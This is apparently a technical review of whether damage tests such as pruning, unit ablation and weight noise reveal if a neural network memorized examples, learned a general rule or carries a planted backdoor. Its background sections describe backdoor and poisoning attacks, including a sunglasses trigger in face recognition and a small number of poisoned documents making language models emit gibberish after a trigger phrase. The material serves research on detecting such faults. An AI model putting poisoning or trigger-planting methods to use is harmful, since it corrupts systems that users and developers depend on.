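# Damage tolerance as a test for memorized, backdoored or brittle behavior in neural networks

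## Kinds of damage and kinds of learned behavior

A damage test deliberately impairs a trained neural network and measures how a given behavior changes. The researcher deletes some of the network's connections, switches off some of its internal parts or adds random noise, then runs the network again on the same inputs. Such experiments are also called ablation, knockout, lesion, masking or perturbation analysis. People run them to shrink models, to find out which parts do what, or to see how a network would perform on faulty hardware. Some behaviors collapse after slight damage while others survive a great deal of it, and researchers in several lines of work try to infer from that difference whether the network memorized particular examples, learned a general rule, or had the behavior planted by someone.

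### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the layer before it produced, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes each total through a simple fixed function. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write the step as

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_i is the list of outputs of layer i, w_i holds its weights, b_i is a set of adjustable offsets and φ is the fixed function. A common choice of φ, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The outputs are called activations, and the component that produces one of them is a neuron. "Unit" is the more general word. It means one neuron or, in the convolutional networks common in image recognition, one channel: a whole grid of neurons that apply the same weights at different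 places in the image.

Training sets a network's weights. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers on the training data, and an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with each input. Developers then check accuracy on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that they kept out of training. The generalization gap is the difference between performance on training data and on new data. For language models, researchers often report perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next.

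### Ways to do damage

Pruning permanently removes weights. *One Shot vs. Iterative*, a 2025 paper on model compression, distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights, from structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, channels or layers. The two can affect accuracy very differently. *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports random deletions in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Deleting up to half of the individual weights in any one of its three upper convolutional layers lowered accuracy from 0.791 to no less than 0.708. Deleting whole units from those layers reduced accuracy roughly in proportion to the number deleted. Engineers who prune for compression usually retrain the network afterwards so that it recovers, but a damage test normally omits retraining.

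Ablation holds a unit's activation at a constant without changing the weights. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set this constant to zero. They had also tried each unit's average activation, but this did more harm than zero, although one might expect it to do less. An experimenter can also ablate a direction, a weighted combination of many units' activations, when no single unit carries the information of interest.

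Noise slightly disturbs all the signals or weights without removing any. Activation noise adds random numbers to the signals passing through the network. Morcos and colleagues scaled this noise to each unit's usual variability. Weight noise changes the parameters. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) set its size as a multiple of the average weight magnitude in the layer. Whatever the method, plotting performance against the amount of damage gives a damage curve, which many papers summarize by the area under it.

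The amount of damage is hard to interpret without knowing how its location was chosen. Damage can be random, or it can be targeted by using a ranking or search to find where it will have the most effect. Sulyok and colleagues trained small image classifiers with only 1% of the possible connections in their main layers, then removed those connections in different orders. When they removed the largest weights first, accuracy fell to its lowest level within the first few percent of removals. When they removed connections in random order, accuracy fell gradually and reached that level at around 80%. When they removed the smallest weights first, the networks could lose about 80% of their connections with only a minor drop in accuracy.

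The gap between targeted and random damage is even wider in large language models. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when noise was added to the input, then switched them off, starting with the most sensitive, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In a 72-billion-parameter model with more than 1.1 billion neurons, switching off just three raised perplexity from about 10 to about 22,000. Switching off as many as 1,000 neurons at random raised it only modestly.

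### Four kinds of behavior, and where known cases come from

To find out whether damage reveals a behavior's origin, experimenters need behaviors whose origin they already know.

A memorized behavior is a correct response that depends on having seen that particular example in training. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, make this exact, using a definition that Feldman had introduced in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). For a training example i,

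mem(i) = P(correct on i, after training with i) − P(correct on i, after training without i)

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means that the network gets the example right only if it has seen it. Computing the score literally, by removing one example at a time, would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those that had happened to include an example with those that had not. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) carried the same comparison over to text documents, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still builds on it.

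An easier way is to make memorization unavoidable. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) assigned random labels to the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training set but 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it scored about 86% on the test set. If only some of the examples are mislabeled, the same network learns both memorized and ordinary answers. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) studies such mislabeled examples alongside atypical but correctly labeled ones. For language models, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained matched pairs of a standard model and a twin whose training text also contained inserted passages, biographies and test questions.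 They randomly varied how often each item appeared, from zero to 256 times, so the items that never appeared serve as controls.

A network that fits shuffled labels has certainly memorized them, but training on such labels is less realistic. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) defined memorization as the behavior of networks trained on noise, and found that networks behave differently on real data, where they learn simple shared patterns first. A damage test that recognizes a network trained on random labels may therefore miss the scattered memorized answers in an ordinary one. Memorized answers also don't mean that a network is bad. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, treats memorization and overfitting as distinct phenomena. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the examples in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had memorization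 scores of 0.3 or more. Removing those examples from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for an equally large random set. Many of the high-scoring examples were rare but genuine cases that help with similar rare cases later.

A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant it by adding the trigger to some training inputs and changing their labels. In one face-recognition attack that Liu and colleagues reproduced, the trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. They superimposed it on the training photographs of 180 people and relabeled them all as one target person. The trained network had a clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary inputs) of 97.8% and an attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted output) of 100%. Souly,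 Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest collection of known cases comes from a US intelligence research program. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 trained models, about half of them trojaned. For many of the image models, the builders also put the trigger on images outside the attacked class and left those labels correct, so that the network had to learn to change its output only when the trigger appeared on the attacked class.

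A behavior is brittle, whatever its origin, if small changes to the input or the network destroy it. An image classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass may fail when the grass is missing, even though nobody planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such learned shortcuts "natural" trojans. They report that false alarms were a problem throughout the program, because a badly trained network that consistently misclassifies one category can look trojaned. Experimenters test for brittleness directly, for instance by changing the background or searching for a small patch that changes the network's answer.

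A robustly learned behavior persists on inputs that weren't in the training data and under small changes to those inputs. The evidence comes from held-out tests, which are only as reliable as the separation between test and training data. Wei and colleagues drew two of their inserted test sets from material newer than the training corpus, to reduce the chance that the model had already been trained on the questions elsewhere. Arithmetic provides stronger evidence because researchers can work out what rule the network has learned. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks on addition modulo 31 (clock arithmetic with 31 hours) and withheld 40% of the number pairs. The networks learned a method that treats numbers as angles and adds the angles. A trigonometric formula fitted to the outputs of two such networks classified every withheld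 pair correctly.

These categories overlap. The sunglasses trigger works on photographs that were never in the training set, so the backdoor is a general rule, though one the owner didn't want. There is no particular reason to expect a test that separates memorized from general behavior to detect it.

### From "it breaks easily" to "it was memorized"

This report examines whether we can infer how a network learned a behavior from the fact that the behavior breaks under slight damage. Morcos and colleagues offer what they call a rough intuition for one version of this inference. They reason that a network that memorizes must store something separate for each example, while one that has found the structure in the data can use a shorter description. The memorizing network therefore uses more of its capacity, so random damage is more likely to hit something the network relies on.

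In that argument, memorization leads to fragility, but an investigator has to infer memorization from fragility. That inference is safe only if little else makes a behavior fragile and memorized behaviors are seldom robust. Both conditions can fail. Morcos and colleagues point out that a memorizing network could become resistant to dropout, a training method that switches off random units, by storing the same information in several places. It would then tolerate a fair amount of damage without generalizing any better. Sager and colleagues showed that fragility can also have another cause. They changed only how strongly the training signal reached each neuron, and got networks that used the same addition method with the work either spread over nearly all neurons of a layer or concentrated in about 60% of them. Under random deletion, the spread-out version scored 0.770 on the normalized area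 under the damage curve and the concentrated one 0.674, a difference that reflects a side effect of the optimizer. The more robust network was also slightly worse on withheld pairs, at 0.976 against 0.998.

Damage tests also differ in whether they examine a whole network, one answer or one input, and the literature often conflates the three. To find out whether a network generalizes or has mostly memorized, researchers compare the damage curves of different networks, averaged over many inputs. To find out whether a network got a particular example right only because it had seen it, they compare answers within that network. When they test whether a single input carries a trigger, such as a new photograph sent to a face-recognition system, they have no correct label to rely on and can only watch how the output changes as the damage grows.

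Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The ImageNet figures come from networks that generalize well but have also memorized many answers. The sunglasses network looks normal on average across clean photographs, and its fault appears only on inputs with the trigger.

### Footprint and redundancy

How a behavior responds to damage depends on its footprint and its redundancy. The footprint is the number of units (or weight directions) the behavior needs to work. A behavior is redundant if more than one route through the network can produce it. A small hypothetical example shows how the two properties can vary separately.

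If a behavior needs all of k units, and each unit in the network independently has a 10% chance of being deleted, the behavior survives with probability 0.9^k. That is 0.59 for k = 5 and 0.005 for k = 50. If the 5-unit behavior has three separate copies, any one of which is sufficient, each copy fails with probability 0.41. All three fail with probability 0.41³ ≈ 0.07, so the behavior survives with probability 0.93. An attacker who knows the layout can still disable the behavior by deleting three units, one from each copy.

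| Invented behavior | Survival when 10% of units go at random | Well-placed deletions needed to kill it |
|---|---|---|
| One 5-unit route | 0.59 | 1 |
| Three copies of a 5-unit route | 0.93 | 3 |
| One 50-unit route | 0.005 | 1 |
| Three copies of a 50-unit route | 0.015 | 3 |

The single 5-unit route is far more likely than the three 50-unit copies to survive random damage (0.59 against 0.015), but it is weaker against targeted damage because one cut disables it. The example doesn't show whether either behavior was memorized.

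Qin and colleagues turned off every combination of the four critical neurons they had found in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Perplexity was about 18 with all four on, stayed below 25 with any three off, and exceeded 1.5 million with all four off. An investigator who turned the neurons off one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much.

Which network tolerates damage better can depend on what is removed first. The spread-out addition networks of Sager and colleagues also beat the concentrated ones, by 0.581 to 0.332, when deletion began with the neurons that had the largest outgoing weights. When it began with the smallest, the concentrated networks did better, keeping accuracy above 0.9 until 62% of the layer's neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the spread-out networks. About a third of the neurons in a concentrated network were nearly unused, so the early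 deletions did not hurt its accuracy. Sulyok and colleagues found a smaller reversal on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Networks that regrew their connections by a prediction rule during training held up slightly better under random removal, while networks that regrew them at random held up slightly better when the largest weights were removed first.

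## Switching off random units to tell memorizing networks from generalizing ones

Morcos and colleagues published the best-known damage test for memorization in 2018. They compared networks that had to memorize their training data with networks that could learn a general rule, switching off units in random order until each network stopped working. The memorizing networks failed after losing fewer units. Other researchers have since found similar patterns with other kinds of damage, but the outcome also depends on the network's design, its training, and which parts the experimenter removes.

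### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues used three image classifiers: a fully connected network with two hidden layers for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They trained versions of each on data with some share of the labels shuffled among the images, so that the networks had to memorize those examples. All the networks reached a training accuracy of about 1, regardless of how many labels were shuffled.

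The experimenters then set a growing fraction of units to zero and recorded the accuracy at each step. They drew the units from every layer in the MNIST network, but only from the last three layers in the two convolutional networks. They repeated this with ten random orders, because any single order might hit important units early. They measured accuracy on the training set, because a network trained on shuffled labels can get new images right only by luck. Accuracy therefore started near 1 in every network. It fell to chance in all of them as more units were removed, but significantly faster in those trained on shuffled labels. A larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster decline, so the test was better at detecting forced memorization than at measuring how much had occurred.

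Morcos and colleagues also tested combinations of units in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by adding gradually more noise to all units at once. They scaled the noise to each unit's variability because a fixed amount would disturb a unit whose activation hardly varies far more than one whose activation varies a lot. The networks trained on shuffled labels were again more sensitive, and this time the difference was consistent.

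Morcos and colleagues set units to zero because setting them to their average activation had done more harm in their CIFAR-10 networks. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, could not reproduce this effect in general. In their fully connected networks, zero did less damage after training with dropout, but the average sometimes did less after training with a penalty on large weights. Damage curves are therefore hard to compare unless the experimenters made the same choice between zero and the average.

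### Why memorizing should use more of the network

The experiments test the intuition that memorizing takes a longer description than following a rule, so a memorizing network should use more directions in its activation space. The difference in description length is large when the labels are shuffled, because no description of shuffled labels is much shorter than the full list. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, that list takes 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits.

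The argument is weak where it infers that a network with a longer description must rely on more directions. In a footnote, Morcos and colleagues say they assume the memorizing network uses a non-negligible fraction of its capacity. Judging by its layer sizes, their CIFAR-10 network had nearly 8 million weights, so the 166,000 bits of memorized labels may take up only a small fraction of that capacity. In principle, a network could store the labels in a small part of itself, where random damage would seldom reach them. The argument makes fragility plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether training produces it.

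### Networks trained on correct labels

Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the unmodified CIFAR-10 data to find out whether the effect also appears without shuffled labels. The networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data and their learning rate, which is the size of the optimizer's steps. The researchers varied the learning rate to get networks that generalized to different degrees.

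The five networks that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200 networks, a larger area under the damage curve went with a smaller generalization error. Much of that relationship came from a jump between clusters of networks, although the trend also appeared within clusters. The learning rate varied across the networks and may have caused both the poor generalization and the fragility, without memorization linking the two.

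Morcos and colleagues also tested the area as a way to choose training settings. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of settings, and ranked them by area and by test accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.914, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They then drew random subsets of 48 combinations and picked the one with the largest area from each. It had the highest test accuracy in the subset only 13% of the time, but was in the top five 83% of the time and in the top ten 98%. On average, its test accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the best combination in the subset.

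The area also tracked overfitting while a single network trained. It began to fall when training loss and test loss diverged, and its rank correlation with test loss was −0.728. (The paper reports this correlation for an MNIST network in its text but for a CIFAR-10 network in a figure caption.) Computing the area requires only training data, so a developer with few labeled examples would not have to set any aside for testing.

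These correlations all compare networks of the same design trained on the same data, and they do not give a threshold below which a network counts as memorizing. An auditor who has one network and no similar ones to compare it with cannot infer much from its area alone.

### Dropout and other training choices

Dropout does nearly the same damage during training as the test does afterwards, and a memorizing network can withstand it by storing copies of the same information. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that training would encourage only as many copies as are needed to withstand the dropout rate (the share of units off at each training step). If a piece of information is stored in three units and each is off with probability 0.2, all three are off together in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. When the tester switches off 60% of the units, that rises to about 22%.

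The experiments used MNIST networks trained on either correct or fully shuffled labels, with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Networks of both kinds lost very little training accuracy until the share of units removed reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster. The dropout rate made little difference to the robustness of networks trained on correct labels. A damage test that stops at 20% of units could therefore miss memorization in a network trained with dropout of 0.2 or above. To avoid this, the tester has to know the dropout rate or remove a share of units well above any likely rate.

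Dropout also changes how much a network memorizes. Arpit and colleagues compared it with other ways of restraining a network during training, including weight penalties and added noise, and found that dropout was the most effective at limiting accuracy on random labels without hurting performance on real ones. If a network trained with dropout tolerates damage well, it may have memorized less, or it may have stored what it memorized in more places.

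Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raises a similar problem. Morcos and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to random ablation, and suggested this might explain why it helps networks generalize. Amjad and colleagues also found batch-normalized networks more robust, but suggested that batch normalization and dropout together might increase redundancy in the deeper layers, in which case the extra robustness would not be evidence about memorization.

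A network's width and starting weights can also shift the curve. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size, and measured how many predictions stayed the same as they switched off random units. With one common method of setting the starting weights, wider networks were much more resistant than narrow ones. With another, which starts from more widely spread weights, extra width added far less resistance. Test accuracy did not fall as width increased in either case. Networks trained on random labels also developed more removable or duplicated units as they grew wider. A wide network that has memorized its training data could therefore tolerate more damage than a narrow one that generalizes.

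Casper and colleagues also give a construction that separates damage tolerance from generalization completely. Take a unit with activity u that feeds the output through a weight θ. Replace it with two identical copies whose weights are ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b), where b is a large number. The output does not change:

½(θ + b)u + ½(θ − b)u = θu

Deleting the second copy, however, shifts the output by ½(b − θ)u, which can be arbitrarily large. The original and altered networks give the same answer to every input, so they generalize equally well, yet the altered one may fail after a single deletion. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but the example rules out any general law that converts a damage curve into a degree of memorization.

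Average accuracy can also hide damage. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply to Morcos and colleagues, Zhou, Sun and colleagues switched off one unit that responded to beds in a network trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy slipped from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. When they removed the five units whose loss most damaged a given class, that class lost about 28% of its accuracy on average, and when they removed ten, it lost more than 40%. Removing five or ten random units made almost no difference. A network whose average accuracy barely changes as random units are removed may therefore still depend heavily on a few units for particular answers.

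### Compressing activations instead of deleting units

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, kept the idea of a damage curve but changed the damage. They fed a network a batch of n images and wrote the activations of a layer with q units as a table A, with one row per image and one column per unit. The ReLU function leaves no negative entries. They then approximated the table as a product of two smaller ones, also without negative entries:

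A ≈ UV, where U is n × k and V is k × q

Non-negative matrix factorization approximates A, the units' activity on a batch of images, as the product UV. Each of the k rows of V is a pattern of activity across the units, and each row of U gives the amount of each pattern in the activity for one image. The experimenters replaced A with UV, ran the rest of the network and measured its accuracy. A small k forces all the images in the batch to share a few patterns. Plotting accuracy against k gives a damage curve, and the area under the curve is large if the network works well at small k.

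Each batch held images with the same label. In a network that has learned what cats have in common, the deeper layers should respond to fifty cats in much the same way. If the "cat" label covers a random mixture of animals and vehicles, the network has to treat the images more individually, and different images will activate different units. An exact factorization needs at least as many patterns as the number of blocks (a set of images crossed with a set of units) needed to cover the table's nonzero entries, so k has to be larger when units are active in irregular combinations.

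Collins and colleagues applied this test layer by layer to 60 CIFAR-10 networks with six levels of label shuffling. Networks trained on partly shuffled labels looked much like those trained on correct labels in the early layers, but were clearly less compressible in the later ones. In networks trained on entirely random labels, the same sequence of changes occurred in earlier layers. So complete shuffling is a doubtful model of ordinary memorization under this test too.

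They then compared methods on 96 CIFAR-10 networks trained with different batch sizes, weight penalties and optimizers, without added label noise. The area under the factorization curve had a correlation of −0.82 with generalization error, compared with −0.61 for random ablation. A linear fit would therefore account for about 67% of the variation with factorization and 37% with random ablation. Random ablation was informative, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it appeared less so than their correlation of 0.914 would suggest. The −0.61 and 0.914 are not directly comparable, because the two sets of networks varied in different settings and the earlier figure is a rank correlation with test accuracy.

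In three training runs, the factorization area peaked almost exactly when test error was lowest, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training. Collins and colleagues also applied the method to VGG-19, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and compared 50 classes within the network. Classes with a larger area tended to have higher test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.78.

### Removing the important directions reverses the ranking

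Collins and colleagues also did the opposite experiment, in which they subtracted the k leading patterns and passed on only the remainder, A − UV. The networks that had not been made to memorize now suffered most. The same happened when they removed the leading directions found by principal component analysis, a related method that allows negative values. They conclude that non-memorizing networks withstand random ablation but not the loss of specific important directions, which contradicts Morcos and colleagues' broader interpretation of their own results.

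Both results make sense if a generalizing network handles each class with a few strong patterns spread over many units, while a memorizing network relies on many weaker patterns. Deleting random units would then weaken each of the generalizing network's patterns only slightly, but subtracting its strongest patterns, the leading directions, would remove most of what it uses. The same subtraction would do less damage to a memorizing network. An auditor who removed the leading directions and took fragility as a sign of memorization would therefore mistake a generalizing network for a memorizing one.

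Capable language models can also depend on a few neurons. The three critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in a 72-billion-parameter model were just as critical in other variants of that model, including the base version. Damage aimed at memorized content can have a much narrower effect. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), zeroing a tiny, carefully chosen share of a model's parameters removed memorized passages with little change on other text. Random damage would have different effects from these targeted changes.

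### Later tests

*AL2* (2020), which proposes a training penalty on a network's activations, reuses the area under the damage curve as one of its measures of generalization. Across eight networks, this measure agreed with the paper's other tests. But during one stretch of training, a network with dropout had a larger area with the penalty than without it, even though it performed about equally well either way. The penalty may have improved something that accuracy did not yet show, or it may only have changed how the activations respond to ablation.

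Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, ran a much larger comparison using 550 image classifiers from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization. They blended each training image x with another image x′, as (1 − α)x + αx′, and measured accuracy as α increased. They blended either the images themselves or the signals after the first layer. They then derived measures from the accuracy curves and scored each by how much it added to what the training settings already predicted, a control that the 200-network experiment lacked. Blending predicted the generalization gap better than Gaussian noise did, and on most tasks their measures beat the competition's winning entry. But performance varied widely. One measure based on blending images of the same class scored 30.54 for one network design trained on CIFAR-10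 and only 0.84 for another, where higher is better.

In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) followed a small network as it moved from memorizing to generalizing. Grokking is the delayed jump in test accuracy that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data. The network learned addition modulo 53 from half of the possible number pairs. At about 1,000 passes through the data, test accuracy was rising, but switching off even a small share of units at random lowered it. By about 1,500 passes, switching off up to 20% of units hardly changed accuracy, which did not fall substantially until about half were off. This fits the earlier findings, but the curves show accuracy on withheld pairs, which was near zero while the network was only memorizing, so they can't show how well the memorized answers withstood damage.

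No one seems to have repeated the shuffled-label experiment directly on transformers, the design behind today's large language models. The closest test compares how well a single model recites memorized text and how well it predicts ordinary text. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a transformer draws on. They used 20,000 passages that Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, could continue word for word. With 396 of its 1,024 heads switched off at random, the model reproduced an average of 4,326 of these passages across five random selections. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 7.56 to 18.30, so its general ability suffered too.

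The drop from 20,000 to 4,326 exaggerates how fragile memorized text is, because this version of the test counted a passage only if the model got all 32 of the next tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly right. If a damaged model still chose each token correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only 0.95³² ≈ 19% of the passages, close to the 22% that remained in the test.

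## Pruning weights, adding weight noise, and flat minima

Researchers can also damage a network more finely, by deleting individual weights or adding noise to them. In most of this work, they compare networks trained on correct labels to see whether those that withstand damage also have smaller generalization gaps. They have developed an explicit theory of why damage tolerance and smaller gaps should go together, but have long disagreed about whether the link exists.

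### Prunability

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, defined a network's prunability as the smallest fraction of its weights that it needs to keep its training loss within a set tolerance. They allowed a rise of 10%:

prunability = smallest p such that L(p) ≤ 1.1 × L(1)

where L(p) is the training loss when a fraction p of the weights remains and the rest are zero. The name is slightly misleading, since a network that is easy to prune has a low prunability. To find the value, they removed 98% of the weights, checked the training loss, and tried progressively smaller removals until the loss came within the limit. They did no retraining. By default they removed the smallest weights, but they also tested a version that removed weights at random.

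Kuhn and colleagues used the fraction of weights left after pruning because the number left is misleading for large networks. When they widened an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, its test error and the fraction left both fell. But the number left rose, which would suggest a more complex network that should generalize worse.

### The bound behind it

The theoretical motivation is a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that puts an upper limit on a network's generalization gap. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct.") It applies to networks whose weights are partly random. The analyst fixes one distribution of weights, P, before seeing the data, and builds another, Q, around the trained weights. If Q is close to P, training has drawn little from the particular examples, which limits how far the network can have overfitted. Kuhn and colleagues adapted a bound of this kind to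 pruning:

expected gap ≤ √{ [ ½(1 − α)‖w‖² + ln(m/δ) + ln c ] / [2(m − 1)] }

The gap on the left is the average generalization gap of networks drawn from Q. On the right, α is the fraction of weights removed, so 1 − α corresponds to p above, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared trained weights. Drawing a network from Q means deleting each weight with probability α and adding standard Gaussian noise to the remaining weights. P works the same way, except that the remaining weights are centered on zero. A deleted weight is zero under both distributions, so it adds nothing to the distance between them, while a remaining weight with trained value w adds w²/2. Each weight remains with probability 1 − α, so the total is ½(1 − α)‖w‖² on average.

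In the other terms, m is the number of training examples, and the bound tightens as m grows. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of training set. The last term, ln c, loosens the bound to account for trying c values of α and keeping the best one. Kuhn and colleagues tried 50 values.

For an invented network with m = 50,000, δ = 0.05, c = 50 and ‖w‖² = 10,000, the bound on the gap is about 0.16 if the network can lose half its weights and about 0.07 if it can lose 90%. If ‖w‖² is 1,000,000 and half the weights are removed, the bound is about 1.6, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

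Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the bound will be empty in this sense for many large networks, and they offer the bound as a reason to run the experiment. It also doesn't quite cover their main measure, because it applies to randomly pruned and noisy copies of a network, while they removed the smallest weights and compared the result with how well the intact network generalizes.

### How well prunability predicts generalization

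Kuhn and colleagues trained 324 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the width, depth, dropout rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation (training on shifted, flipped and cropped copies of the images). They ranked the networks by prunability and by generalization gap, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Kendall's τ was 0.65, so prunability ordered about 82% of pairs correctly.

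They compared it with several other measures. One was tolerance of weight noise, measured as the largest noise, scaled to the size of each weight, that raised training loss by no more than 10%. Another was the training loss summed over the whole run, which is low for networks that learn quickly. The measure that took the most compute used margins, which are the distances between the training examples and the points where the network's answer would change.

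| Measure | τ, all 324 networks | τ, only dropout varies | Average τ, varying one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability, smallest weights removed | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Prunability, random weights removed | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Tolerance of weight noise | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Summed training loss | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Margins | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Prunability's success in predicting generalization comes mostly from networks that differ in dropout. Among networks that differed only in width, τ was 0.16, and for depth it was 0.23. For data augmentation and weight decay it was close to zero. Dropout could make a network more tolerant of pruning, as with random ablation of units, even if it improved generalization by some other route. Kuhn and colleagues also ran a statistical test to separate a direct causal link from a shared cause such as a training setting. Prunability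 scored 0.03 and margins scored 0.18, and they concluded that a direct link between prunability and generalization was somewhat less likely.

A harder test used double descent, in which test loss first falls as a network gets wider, then rises, then falls again. Any measure that only grows or only shrinks with width must fail somewhere along this curve. Across convolutional networks of 32 widths trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, prunability tracked test loss with a τ of 0.36, compared with 0.14 for weight noise. It was much less useful for predicting test error, the share of wrong answers (0.13). With a second network design, prunability barely outperformed weight noise, at 0.48 against 0.45 for test loss and 0.76 against 0.74 for test error.

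Pruning and weight noise are closely related, since deleting a weight of 0.3 is the same as adding −0.3 to it. To compare the two, Kuhn and colleagues pruned the smallest weights in one copy of a network and moved the same weights in another copy by the same total amount in a random direction. Pruning raised the training loss more than noise did, but in one of the two designs it sometimes lowered the test loss, which noise never did. They suggest that pruning may simplify the network while noise only disturbs it, but they leave the explanation open.

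### Pruning that hurts more during training

At first sight, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, found the opposite. They pruned networks while training was still going on and recorded how much test accuracy dropped immediately after each round:

instability = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Instability is the fraction of a network's accuracy lost immediately after pruning, so a fall from 80% to 60% is an instability of 0.25. The experiments used two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, and removed whole units from the last four convolutional layers until 42% of VGG11's parameters and 46% of ResNet18's were gone. Different runs removed the units with the smallest weights or activations, the units with the largest, or random units. Runs in which pruning did more immediate harm tended to finish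 with higher test accuracy. The correlation between stability (1 minus instability) and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18.

The benefit has limits. Removing the largest units from VGG11 was already disruptive, and doing it in fewer, bigger rounds lowered the final accuracy. In ResNet18, removing the largest units no longer beat removing the smallest when the total removed rose from 46% to 59% of the parameters.

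The two findings are compatible because Kuhn and colleagues damaged networks after training and did not let them recover, while Bartoldson and colleagues damaged networks that then trained further and adapted to the damage. The immediate drop in accuracy in the Bartoldson experiments also depends on which units the experimenter chooses to remove, so it only partly reflects the network itself.

When Bartoldson and colleagues set the largest units' weights to zero for only 50 training batches and then let them train again, the network ended up about as accurate as one that had lost them permanently. Adding random noise to the weights for 1,105 batches also improved accuracy substantially. Pruning during training therefore seems to work much as dropout does, by training the rest of the network to work without some of its parts. VGG11 networks pruned more disruptively were less sensitive to small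 changes in their weights at the end of training. In both studies, the finished networks that generalized better were also more tolerant, although Bartoldson and colleagues tested tolerance of small weight changes and did not measure prunability.

### Sharpness and the rescaling objection

Training ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights from which small changes no longer reduce the loss. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. With L(w) for the training loss at weights w and d for a small change to them, two common measures are

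average sharpness = average of L(w + d) − L(w) over random d

worst-case sharpness = largest L(w + d) − L(w) over all d up to a given size

For very small changes, both depend on the curvature of the loss, given by a table of second derivatives called the Hessian. Average sharpness is proportional to the Hessian's trace, the sum of the curvatures along each weight.

There are two main arguments for why flat minima should generalize. One is that the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted version of the one for training data, and a shift matters less where the surface is flat. The other is based on description length. If the weights can vary without harm, they can be written with fewer digits, so the network is simpler. This resembles Morcos and colleagues' reasoning that a memorizing network needs a longer description.

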